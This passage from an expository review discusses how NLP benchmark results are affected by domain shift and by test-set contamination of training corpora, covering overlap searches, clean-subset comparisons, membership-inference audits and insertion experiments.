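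The prompted model gained only 1.9 points over T5-large on SST, even though SST's sentences came from a public website. This is weak evidence against coverage, because T5-large was also pretrained on web text. If both models had been trained on film reviews, that exposure would raise both scores and have little effect on the difference between them.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for large language models. They regard the passage of time as the only confirmed shift for these models, and measuring it would require tests released after the training data were collected.

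### Source drop and target drop

Every drop so far uses the model's score on its own training domain as the reference point. Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this the source drop and propose a second measure, the target drop, to accompany it. Write A(S→T) for the accuracy on domain T of a model fine-tuned on domain S. Then

source drop = A(S→S) − A(S→T)

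target drop = A(T→T) − A(S→T)

The source drop compares one model on two tests. The target drop compares two models on one test, and shows how much accuracy the model loses because it learned from the wrong domain. Subtracting one from the other gives

source drop − target drop = A(S→S) − A(T→T)

This difference is positive if the source domain is easier than the target for a model trained on the same domain as its test.

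Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Large to answer questions about news articles from CNN or the Daily Mail, and measured the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on CNN | Tested on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 67.2 | 59.8 |
| Daily Mail | 65.5 | 61.2 |

The source drop is 7.4 points from CNN to the Daily Mail and −4.3 points in the other direction, while the target drops are 1.4 and 1.7 points. The source drops differ so much because the Daily Mail questions are harder, so they are a ‌poor measure of how well the model generalises. Training on the other outlet's articles lowers the score by only about a point and a half either way. Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that the scores depended mostly on the test set.

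Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models and found that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. The abstract of an earlier version, *Measuring the Robustness of Natural Language Processing Models to Domain Shifts*, reports that in a significant proportion of shifts, only one of the source and target drops was positive.

Pretraining still helps after this correction. For models trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the target drop was 23.8 points for the lowest-scoring LSTM, 5.0 for BERT Large and 4.6 for RoBERTa. The difficulty of SST-2 cannot explain this gap of about 19 points between the LSTM and the pretrained models, because target drop is measured against a model trained on SST-2.

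A similar calculation is possible for prompted models. Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo with examples either from Amazon or, where available, from the target dataset's training data. The source drop is how much its score falls from the Amazon test to the shifted test when both prompts use Amazon examples. The target drop is how much its score on the shifted test rises when target examples replace the Amazon ones.

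| Shifted test | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| SemEval | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| SST | 12.7 | −0.1 |

By the usual measure, GPT-3.5-turbo loses between 10 and 23 points outside Amazon. Prompting it with examples from the target domain instead recovers almost none of that loss. This recovery, the target drop, would probably be larger with fine-tuning, which changes a model much more than a few examples in a prompt do. Even so, it is hard to argue that the model did worse on tweets because its prompt contained product reviews. It may already have learned how tweets express sentiment, or its general language ability may have been enough.

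### Tests that became easy and tests that stayed hard

By 2023, some standard robustness tests were too easy to be useful. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 combinations of a training set with a shifted or deliberately difficult test set. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. For 14 of the combinations, at least one model scored above 90% on the unshifted test and lost at most 3 points on the shifted one. They advise against using these 14 for further research on robustness, especially because a small model could often achieve these results.

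Some shifts were never difficult, so these 14 cases don't necessarily show that pretraining has turned an OOD test into an in-distribution one. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a bag-of-words model with no pretraining was trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants. It scored 82.2% on further reviews of Chinese restaurants and at least as high on reviews of American, Italian and Japanese ones. Reviewers praise restaurants in much the same words whatever the cuisine, so a small drop on such a test is weak evidence either way.

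Other tests stayed hard. Gupta and colleagues looked at the models that scored at least 85% on the unshifted test and took the best result on each challenge set, a collection of items built to expose weaknesses. The best accuracy on the hardest round of ANLI was 49.6%. On PAWS-QQP, where models judge whether two similarly worded questions mean the same thing, it was 50.9%, about as good as guessing. Sentiment was again the exception, with the best model scoring at least 94.5% on every sentiment challenge set.

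These failures provide little evidence about how models handle unfamiliar domains. ANLI's premises come mainly from Wikipedia, which is among the most common sources in pretraining corpora, so the models had very probably read a lot of similar text, and perhaps the same articles. They failed because people wrote the second sentence of each pair to mislead them. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove whether a benchmark's text is familiar to a model.

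Some of the failures probably come from fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, the largest T5 model, on WANLI, a dataset of difficult sentence pairs generated with GPT-3. On several challenge sets, the resulting model was more robust than models fine-tuned on older data. It no longer failed on any part of HANS, a test for models that infer agreement between two sentences from shared words. A change in pretraining cannot explain this, since T5-11B was also among the models fine-tuned on the older data. However, Gupta and colleagues judged robustness here by the gap between scores on the unshifted test and the challenge set. The WANLI model scored only 78.3% on its unshifted test, and a lower score there makes a small gap easier to achieve.

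Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained further on instructions for many tasks, is also a case of known exposure. Gupta and colleagues tested it on contrast sets, which are small groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers. For all but one of the datasets, the instruction data included the dataset's own training items, so the model had both domain and task exposure. It still got whole groups right much less often than single original items. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a model that answers 90% of items correctly would get only 81% of pairs right if its errors were independent. But on several datasets the model beat earlier accuracy records without a matching improvement on groups. Exposure of this kind can raise a benchmark score without making the underlying skill consistent.

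### When is a test out-of-distribution for a language model?

Studies of prompted models need some reason to call a test OOD, and the reasons are often weak. Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B, and they justify the OOD label in a footnote by noting that Mistral's instruction data did not include the standard training sets. This would rule out one way the model could have seen the tasks, but it does not rule out exposure during pretraining, which matters most here because they used the base model, which has no instruction training.

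Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, assume that their two test sets, 300 Flipkart reviews and 100 medical cases from the DDXPlus dataset, are out-of-distribution. They suggest that Flipkart's domain is likely to be underrepresented in the training data, but they do not check. This is doubtful, because the reviews come from a public dataset and product reviews are common on the web.

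The results made Yang, Tab and colleagues doubt it too. They asked each model to rewrite the reviews in the style of examples that they treated as in-distribution, and then classify the rewritten reviews. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 85.0% for Mixtral, an open model with 45 billion parameters, but fell from 75.7% to 75.2% for the smaller Llama-2-13B. They concluded that Flipkart might be less OOD for Mixtral than for the Llama models. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because with 300 reviews the standard error of each score is more than 2 points. The reasoning is also risky, because if good performance is a reason to reclassify a test as in-distribution, no model can ever show good OOD performance. Mixtral scored only 37% on the medical cases and Llama-2-13B 21%. By the same logic, those scores would make the cases OOD, though they may just be difficult.

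Another approach is to change the text. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a suite of tests for GPT models, rewrites film-review sentences in other styles. It replaces single words with archaic ones such as "hath", adds misspellings, or paraphrases whole sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry or tweets. *aiXamine* (2025), a test platform, applies the same method to SST-2 sentences and defines OOD data as data not represented in the model's training distribution.

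It is unclear whether the rewritten sentences meet that definition. Shakespeare and the Bible are among the most widely copied texts in English, and a web corpus probably contains many copies of both. The combination of biblical style with film criticism may be rare, so handling it could still test transfer, but more narrowly than the definition implies. Some of the rewrites also hardly change the style. One of *aiXamine*'s Shakespearean examples calls a film "a most refreshingly serious look at young women", which could appear in a newspaper today.

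Rewriting can also change the meaning. In *DecodingTrust*, a sentence about a film that will affect anyone with "family trauma" is rewritten in one version to refer to people whose family has "ever been maimed". The sentiment label is probably still correct here, but it may not be after every rewrite. Gupta and colleagues examined five automatic methods for altering test items to fool a classifier. On sentence-pair inference, three of them changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases, according to GPT-4, whose judgements were wrong an estimated 10–20% of the time. Those methods differ from style rewriting, and inference labels are more fragile than sentiment labels, but a drop in accuracy after style rewriting may still partly reflect labels that no longer fit. A model that has memorised the original sentence may also recognise the rewritten one.

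### What accuracy cannot separate

The missing quantity can be written down. Let A_P(S→T) be the accuracy on domain T of a model pretrained on corpus P and fine-tuned on S. Let P′ be the same corpus with all text from domain T replaced by an equal amount of other text. The effect of domain exposure is then

A_P(S→T) − A_P′(S→T)

Benchmarks report a model's score but not what it would have scored without similar text in its pretraining corpus, so the published score alone doesn't show how much that exposure contributed. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on IMDb and tested on SST-2, scores 91.0%. If it would score 90% without any film reviews in its pretraining corpus, exposure to them contributes 1 point, and nearly all of RoBERTa's advantage over older models must have another source. If it would score 80%, the level that a convolutional network with GloVe vectors reached, exposure contributes 11 points,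 which is RoBERTa's whole advantage over that network.

Adding more scores of the same kind does not help. The source drop also uses A_P(S→S) and the target drop also uses A_P(T→T), but both scores come from models pretrained on the same corpus P. Effective robustness adds the scores of baseline models, which differ from the pretrained model in much more than their exposure to T. RoBERTa and BERT were pretrained on different corpora, but those corpora also differ in size and diversity, and the models differ in training procedure. Even knowing the exact value of the difference would not separate item exposure from domain exposure, because replacing all film reviews would also remove any copies of the test sentences. Separating the two requires searching the corpus for the test items, or training a model on a corpus that omits those items but keeps the rest of the domain.

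## Searching training corpora for test items

Developers who have a model's training corpus can find copies of the test items with a simple search. It is harder to work out how many points those copies added to the model's score.

### The clean-subset comparison

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A typical overlap search has five steps:

1. Put the test item in lower case and remove its punctuation, so that small differences in formatting do not hide a copy.
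2. Cut the item into overlapping n-grams. The invented sentence "A sly, tender film that never wastes a scene" has nine words and so contains two 8-grams, one starting at "a" and one at "sly".
3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the corpus.
4. Give the item a score, such as the share of its n-grams that occur in the corpus, and flag the item if the score is above a threshold.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on all items with its accuracy on the clean subset, which is the items that the search did not flag.

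Thresholds for flagging a test item vary widely. Some researchers flag an item after a single match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses strings of 50 characters instead of n-grams, and classes an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur in the corpus and as dirty if at least 80% do.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the search flags 300 of them. The model answers 240 of the flagged items correctly (80%) and 420 of the other 700 (60%), so it scores 66% overall. The estimated gain from exposure is 66 − 60 = 6 points. If f is the flagged share of the test,

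estimated gain = A(all) − A(clean) = f · (A(flagged) − A(clean))

which here is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

This calculation assumes that, without exposure, the model would have got 60% of the flagged items right, as it did on the clean ones. If the true figure is u, the real gain is f · (A(flagged) − u). That gain is zero if the flagged items are easier and u is 80%, and 9 points if they are harder and u is 50%. Nobody observes u, and there is little reason to expect it to equal the clean accuracy, because items that appear on the web differ from items that do not. For example, a question about a famous event is likely both to have many copies online and to be easy.

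### GPT-3 and the leaked passages

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this comparison for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. They had tried to remove test items from the training data before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged every item that shared any n-gram with the corpus, where n was between 8 and 13 words for most tests. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged. Accuracy on the unflagged items was usually close to accuracy on the whole test, so they concluded that either the search had flagged too much or contamination had little effect.

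The search of GPT-3's training data for test items flagged too many. It covered the whole filtered web collection, although GPT-3 trained on only 40% of those documents. It flagged 25% of the items in a German–English translation test, but Brown and colleagues found no pairs of translated sentences among the matches they inspected. Most of the matches were snippets of news in one language.

The most extreme cases were three reading-comprehension tests, in which the model answers questions about a given passage. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

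| Test | Items | Flagged | F1, all items | F1, clean subset | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 7,315 | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 11,136 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 8,898 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 |

In every match Brown and colleagues inspected, the corpus contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. Estimates for this same kind of exposure ranged from −9.8 to 7.0 points. QuAC's clean subset has only 38 items, so its standard error could be as large as 8 points. DROP's has 638, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Brown and colleagues think DROP's clean items come from a slightly different distribution than the flagged ones.

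"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that having read a passage before gives GPT-3 little unfair advantage, since the prompt supplies the passage anyway. That is a fair answer to the worry that GPT-3 memorised the answers, but it doesn't make reading-comprehension tests such as DROP out-of-distribution relative to the training corpus. About 93% of DROP's questions share text with that corpus, so the model could have read almost all of a test's text even if none of the answers leaked.

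On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the search flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset than on the whole test. Brown and colleagues found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise text. They therefore suspected that the items the test's writers had copied from web pages were simply easier. They could not prove this, since a small model may also memorise some text, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

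### Searches of open corpora

Outsiders can run the same kind of search when a corpus is public. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* searched for test inputs in C4, the 156-billion-token web corpus used to train T5. It counted only exact copies of the whole input, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The highest and lowest match rates in the GLUE benchmark both came from QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions, so here too the source text had leaked far more than the material the test's builders added.

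For SST-2, the rate was 11.0%, or about 200 of the 1,821 test sentences. Seeing a share f of the test items in training can raise accuracy by roughly f · (1 − u) at most, where u is the share of those items the model would have got right anyway. If a model trained on C4 would otherwise get 80% of those sentences right, the limit is 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 points. RoBERTa beat the LSTM on SST-2 by about 27 points. RoBERTa was trained on a different corpus, and exact matching misses copies that differ by a word, but verbatim copies would have to be far more common than in C4 to explain that lead. Most of it must come from something else, possibly the thousands of other film reviews in the corpus.

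*What's In My Big Data?* extended the search to 82 test sets and four corpora. It covered only tasks with at least two inputs, such as a pair of sentences, which excluded SST-2 because sentiment classification has a single input. An item counted as contaminated if a single document contained all of its inputs. In 15 of the test sets, at least 5% of the items were in one of the corpora. The paper describes the other 67 as not found, though some may have had matches for fewer than 5% of their items. RedPajama had the most contamination. It contained more than half of the items in eight of the 15 sets, including every item of COPA, a small test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event.

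*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) pooled researchers' findings into 566 entries on 91 datasets. Of these entries, 432 reported some contamination, including 317 that reported it in test sets. Leaks are therefore common, but researchers probably look for them where they expect them, so these counts can't give the rate for a typical benchmark.

### Questions with and without their answers

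In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models for contamination. They mostly could not inspect the models' training data, so they searched the web instead. They joined each multiple-choice question to its correct answer, searched Bing for the combined text, and checked whether the matching page was also in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text. They flagged an item if it scored above 0.75 against the page on METEOR, a similarity measure that tolerates inserted words and changed word endings. A flagged item could have been in a model's training data, but this method cannot confirm that it was.

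The share of test items flagged ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, which people wrote from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. It was 29.1% for MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. Most of the pages gave the answer as well as the question, but Li and colleagues found 678 MMLU questions on pages without the answers, which allows a direct comparison.

All 15 models scored lower on those 678 questions than on the clean ones, 14 of them by about 9 to 15 points. Seeing a question in training is very unlikely to have made the models worse at answering it. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions have no answer online because they are hard. If so, their other conclusion, that exposure without the answer does not raise scores, is poorly supported. For example, if exposure added 3 points and the questions were 13 points harder, the models would score 10 points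 lower, which is consistent with the results.

The C-Eval results are better evidence because some of the models act as a control. Yi 6B, which was trained on Chinese as well as English, scored 67.2% on the clean questions and 81.2% on those that were online with their answers. Mistral 7B, which Li and colleagues treat as a purely English model, scored 47.2% and 46.1% respectively. If the questions found online were just easier, Mistral should have scored higher on them too. Its Chinese may be too weak for it to benefit from easier questions, but it scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference suggests that Yi did better on those questions because they were in its training data.

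### Which overlap measure predicts a gain

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used the estimated gain to judge the search methods. They reasoned that a good overlap measure flags the items on which exposure helped, so a measure that yields a larger estimated gain is probably better. They compared four measures on 13 benchmarks, using seven Llama 1 and Pythia models, whose corpora they could search.

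The longest match was the most successful measure. With it, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 with the other measures. If an item of 20 tokens shares one run of eight tokens with a blog post and a different run of eight with a news article, a measure that adds up all matches scores it at 16/20, or 80%. The longest match scores it at 8/20, or 40%, because no single document contains more than that. It therefore gives lower scores to items made of stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the", which turn up in many unrelated texts.

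Singh and colleagues also found that searches for longer n-grams miss too much contamination. On PIQA, shortening the n-grams from ten tokens to eight raised the share of items with any match from 33.8% to 67.9% and increased the estimated gain from contamination. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the corpus also hid apparent gains. With the best settings, the estimated gains for the largest Llama 1 model were about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 points on the programming test HumanEval, and at least 10 points on MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier reports, including GPT-3's, underestimated the effect of contamination.

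This conclusion may be too strong. Choosing the measure with the largest gain also favours measures that happen to flag easy items, a risk that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the threshold separately for each model and benchmark by maximising a z-score:

z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single items and N is the size of the clean subset. In the worked example above, σ is about 0.47 and N is 700, so z is about 3.4, which is clearly significant. It would be just as significant if the 300 flagged items were merely easier. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also pushes the estimate upwards.

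The estimated effect of exposure to test items can depend heavily on the rule used to flag them. Singh and colleagues estimate that exposure raised the MMLU score of Llama 1 65B by at least 10 points, while Li and colleagues found that the same model scored 1.2 points lower on flagged MMLU items than on clean ones. The two groups may have prompted the model differently, but they differed mainly in which items they flagged.

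A search can flag a large share of a benchmark's items even when models gain nothing from the overlap. Up to about half of COPA had matches in the Llama 1 corpus or the Pile, on which Pythia was trained, with no measurable effect on any model. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items, yet Pythia did no better on them. Singh and colleagues treat such matches as false positives, but note that the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit from the matching text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, largely follows their method and flags 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with almost no estimated gain. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the search matched so much of the test that Meta could not estimate a gain.

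Removing the matches from the training data and training again avoids comparing easy items with hard ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for three versions of a pretraining dataset, and average accuracy changed by no more than it normally does between training runs. This tested only modest exposure, because the search used 13-grams and flagged fewer than 0.3% of the items in nine of the twelve tasks. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that 13-grams are too long to find much of the overlap that matters.

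### Reworded copies

A search for shared word sequences can miss a test item that someone has reworded. Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each test item repeatedly until an overlap search no longer flagged it. In one GSM8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the wording changed in the same way, while the numbers and the solution stayed the same.

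They then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the reworded tests. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Translated copies were just as hard to detect. After training on a Chinese version of the MMLU questions and options, the model scored 80.9% on the English original.

These effects are upper limits, not typical values. For MMLU, the model was fine-tuned on the reworded test alone, for 16 passes, whereas a reworded item in a pretraining corpus may appear once among trillions of tokens. The experiment does show that an n-gram search can find nothing even when a model has trained very heavily on reworded test items.

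Yang, Chiang and colleagues propose a search in two stages. A program first turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the training texts closest to each test item. A strong language model then judges whether any of them is a reworded copy. They applied this method to public training data and found that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with parts of RedPajama and of StarCoder-Data, a corpus of code. They also found reworded copies of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5, so synthetic data can introduce contamination even if no one copies a test file. Researchers have since searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates.

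The second stage has to set a boundary between text that copies a test item and text that only teaches what the item tests. Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty with factual questions when they tried an embedding search in a pilot study. A model can answer such a question only if its training data contained the fact in some form, and they would not count every sentence stating that fact as contamination.

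### Similarity and frequency

If familiarity explains high scores, as the coverage view holds, accuracy should rise as the corpus contains more text that resembles the test item, even if none of that text is a copy. There is some evidence of this. Li and colleagues grouped items by their METEOR similarity to text online and found that the accuracy of Llama-2 70B generally rose with similarity on C-Eval, HellaSwag and the science test ARC, but they report no such trend for MMLU. *What's In My Big Data?* cites Razeghi and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that models often do better on things that occur frequently in their training data.

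Easy items are a problem here too. Common words, small numbers and famous people appear often in any corpus, and questions about them also tend to be easy for people who have read none of it. A correlation between frequency and accuracy is therefore consistent with the coverage view but doesn't confirm it. Stronger evidence would be that a term's frequency in one model's corpus predicts that model's accuracy better than it predicts the accuracy of a model trained on a different corpus, as in the comparison of Yi and Mistral on Chinese questions.

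### Testing models whose training data is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training corpora of most commercial models. They can sometimes see the probability a model gives to each token, and several tests use these probabilities to check for signs that the model was trained on the test items.

One test, which Singh and colleagues attribute to Oren and colleagues (2023), uses the order of the items. A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order, which a model trained on that file may have learned. The tester joins the items in their published order, records the total probability that the model gives to the text, and repeats the measurement on many random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the file and the order of the items carries no meaning, the published order should score no higher on average than a shuffled one. The chance of it beating all of 99 random shuffles by luck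 is 1 in 100.

Unlike the clean-subset comparison, the test is not affected by how easy the items are, because every version contains the same ones. But it can detect only a dataset that the model was trained on in order. Training on SST-2's sentences from hundreds of separate review pages would not make a model assign a higher probability to the order in the benchmark file.

Dataset inference drops the requirement about order. The tester needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark's training items, and a comparison set that the model has certainly not seen but that is otherwise the same kind of text. The test then works as follows:

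1. For each text in both sets, compute several measures of how well the model predicts it, such as its average loss or the probability of its most surprising tokens.
2. With part of each set, train a simple classifier to tell suspect texts from comparison texts by these measures.
3. Apply the classifier to the remaining texts and test whether the suspect texts receive higher scores on average. A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence of training.

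Averaging over many texts can reveal whether a model has seen them, even when the signal is too weak to detect in a single text. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 suspect texts an average score of 0.52 and 1,000 comparison texts an average of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 0.009, so the gap of 0.02 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. A test this sensitive can easily mislead, because the suspect texts would produce the same gap if they were slightly easier to predict for some unrelated reason.

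*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two other methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including many whose training data was known. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

Dataset inference did well when the comparison set was sound. With texts from the Pile and Pythia models, where the tester knows which texts the developers held out, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It did worse with OLMo 2, an open model whose later training included the GSM8K training items but not those of MMLU or DROP. It correctly flagged the GSM8K training items for all three model sizes, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP every time. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test items of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style, and that the method picked up this difference. (If some of the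 MMLU or DROP items were in OLMo 2's web text, a few of these alarms may have been correct.)

Post-hoc dataset inference trains a small language model to imitate the suspect set and uses the text it writes as the comparison set. The method was right in only 12 of the 32 Pile cases, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good imitator. With an imitator trained on nearly all the available text, it was right in 23. On OLMo 2, it was right in 13 of the 15 cases it could run, but always answering "no" would have done almost as well, because 12 of those 13 were for items on which the model had not trained.

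*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that studies often report two separate failures together. An audit can be invalid because the comparison set differs in content from the suspect set, or it can be too small to detect the exposure that occurred. The false alarms on MMLU and DROP look like the first failure. The second can cause missed cases, which were also common. Dataset inference failed to detect training on a set of medical exam questions in all seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues tested.

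*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes that benchmark builders prevent invalid comparisons by setting aside a random part of the items before release. Because the split is random, a later difference between the two parts cannot come from difficulty or style, except by chance. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU all lack such a matched set. Even with fair comparisons, tests of whether a model has seen a text may detect little. The paper notes that tests based on probabilities perform close to chance on such comparisons. A published method that used a model's internal activations instead reached an AUC of only 54.0 for texts seen once and 51.9 for texts seen twice, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

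A matched set would isolate item exposure, but it could not reveal domain exposure, because both parts come from the same domain. Training on a million film reviews, for example, would help a model equally on the released and the withheld sentences. CoDeC, the third method in Zarzecki and colleagues' audit, may be more useful for detecting domain exposure. It measures how well a model predicts an item, then repeats the measurement with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The extra item usually helps when the material is new to the model, because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it tends to help little or even hurt when the material is already familiar. The contamination score is the share of items for which the extra item makes prediction worse.

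CoDeC flagged all 32 Pile cases, including the 16 with held-out texts, so Zarzecki and colleagues count half of its results there as wrong. Those 16 results are wrong as a test of item exposure, but all 32 would be right as a test of domain exposure, because Pythia had trained on plenty of other text from the same sources. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend CoDeC only as a coarse indicator for comparing models or datasets. On OLMo 2, its scores fell as the models grew, and the scores for datasets used in later training overlapped with those for benchmarks the model had not trained on.

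## Experiments that add test items or near copies to the training data

Experimenters can measure how exposure to test items changes a model's score, which a corpus search cannot show, by controlling which items the model trains on. They split a test at random, add one half to the training data, and compare the model's accuracy on the two halves. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a large difference in accuracy must come from the exposure. They can also train a second model without the additions and give both models the same test. Each condition needs its own training run, so most of these experiments use small models or add the items only during fine-tuning.

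### Memorising a label and using it

In an early experiment, Magar and Schwartz (2022, *Data Contamination*) pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled film-review sentences from SST-5, a version of the sentiment treebank with five labels instead of two. They included 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 "seen" test sentences in the mixture, and held out another 1,000 "unseen" test sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on the training sentences and tested it on both test sets.

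Memorisation here means how much more often the pretrained model fills in the correct label for a sentence seen in pretraining than for an unseen one, before fine-tuning. Exploitation is the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen sentences after fine-tuning. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the SST-5 data, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. A model can therefore memorise test labels with almost no improvement in its accuracy on the task.

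Both results come from corpora that are tiny by current standards. In the smaller corpus, 100 copies of 2,000 short sentences make up roughly 6% of the text. Adding more Wikipedia text reduced exploitation in BERT Base but increased it to 2 to 4 points in BERT Large, so dilution alone may not prevent exploitation in larger models.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch and added whole tests to the corpus, either as plain text or with prompts and answers. On SQuAD, adding the text alone raised the F1 score from 9.1 to 9.8, and including prompts and answers raised it to 11.5. On SST-2, the text alone raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%. This is weak evidence that reading unlabelled film sentences helps, because 55.8% of the test sentences were positive, and always answering "positive"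 would have beaten every version of the model.

Scores on several tests rose with the number of copies in the training data up to about ten, then fell, in some cases below the score of the uncontaminated model. Jiang and colleagues also checked the clean-subset comparison on a model that had trained on every test item with its answer. They used Llama 2's overlap rule to sort the items into groups from clean to dirty, and the model scored about the same on every group. Similar scores on flagged and unflagged items therefore do not prove that exposure had no effect.

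### Translation pairs in a corpus of 325 billion tokens

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translation at a much larger scale, training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens each. They first searched the corpus for the test items and discarded the roughly 10% of items that already overlapped heavily with it. Then they continued training from checkpoints of a partly trained clean model, replacing a few of the original examples with test items. This takes less compute than training from scratch and keeps the clean and contaminated models alike in almost every other way.

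They varied three things:

- **Content:** the source sentence alone, its translation alone, or both together as a prompted pair.
- **Timing:** 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly over that period.
- **Copies:** 1, 10 or 100 of each item.

BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference translation. Inserting full pairs raised BLEU scores by up to 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 9 points for the 1-billion-parameter model. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one.

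Translation pairs are also good training material, so inserting them might simply have made the models better translators. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on the following year's edition of the same translation test, which they had not inserted. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the inserted test than on the new one. Where the gap was largest, most of the gain therefore came from seeing the test items rather than from better translation.

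Inserting only one side of each translation pair made almost no difference to this comparison. If the same is true of classification, it matters little that a web corpus contains SST-2's sentences without their labels. But classification may differ from translation, because it is usually possible to tell from a review sentence whether the critic liked the film, and much harder to predict the exact wording of a reference translation from the source sentence.

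The effect also depended on when the test items appeared in training. When they appeared in a single burst, scores jumped and then decayed. For German to English, with 100 copies, a gain of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 further training steps. Late bursts left a larger effect at the end of training than early ones, and spreading the items evenly left the largest. Kocyigit and colleagues worry more about evenly spread leaks than late ones, because developers normally shuffle their training data.

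Magar and Schwartz found nearly the opposite for exploitation, which reached 17 points after early exposure and was absent after late exposure. The difference may come from fine-tuning, which followed pretraining in their experiment but not in the translation study. Memorisation, which they measured before fine-tuning, stayed relatively high even after late exposure.

### Near copies in Olmo 3's training data

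All these insertions were exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, study semantic duplicates instead, and call training on them soft contamination. They count both reworded tasks and harder tasks that include the test task. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In Olmo 3's training data, they found another function that does the same job with a different algorithm.

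Like Yang, Chiang and colleagues, they searched by embedding and then used a language model to judge the closest matches. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test item, Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 candidates from each training dataset, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

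They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Standard filters would have caught very few of these. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

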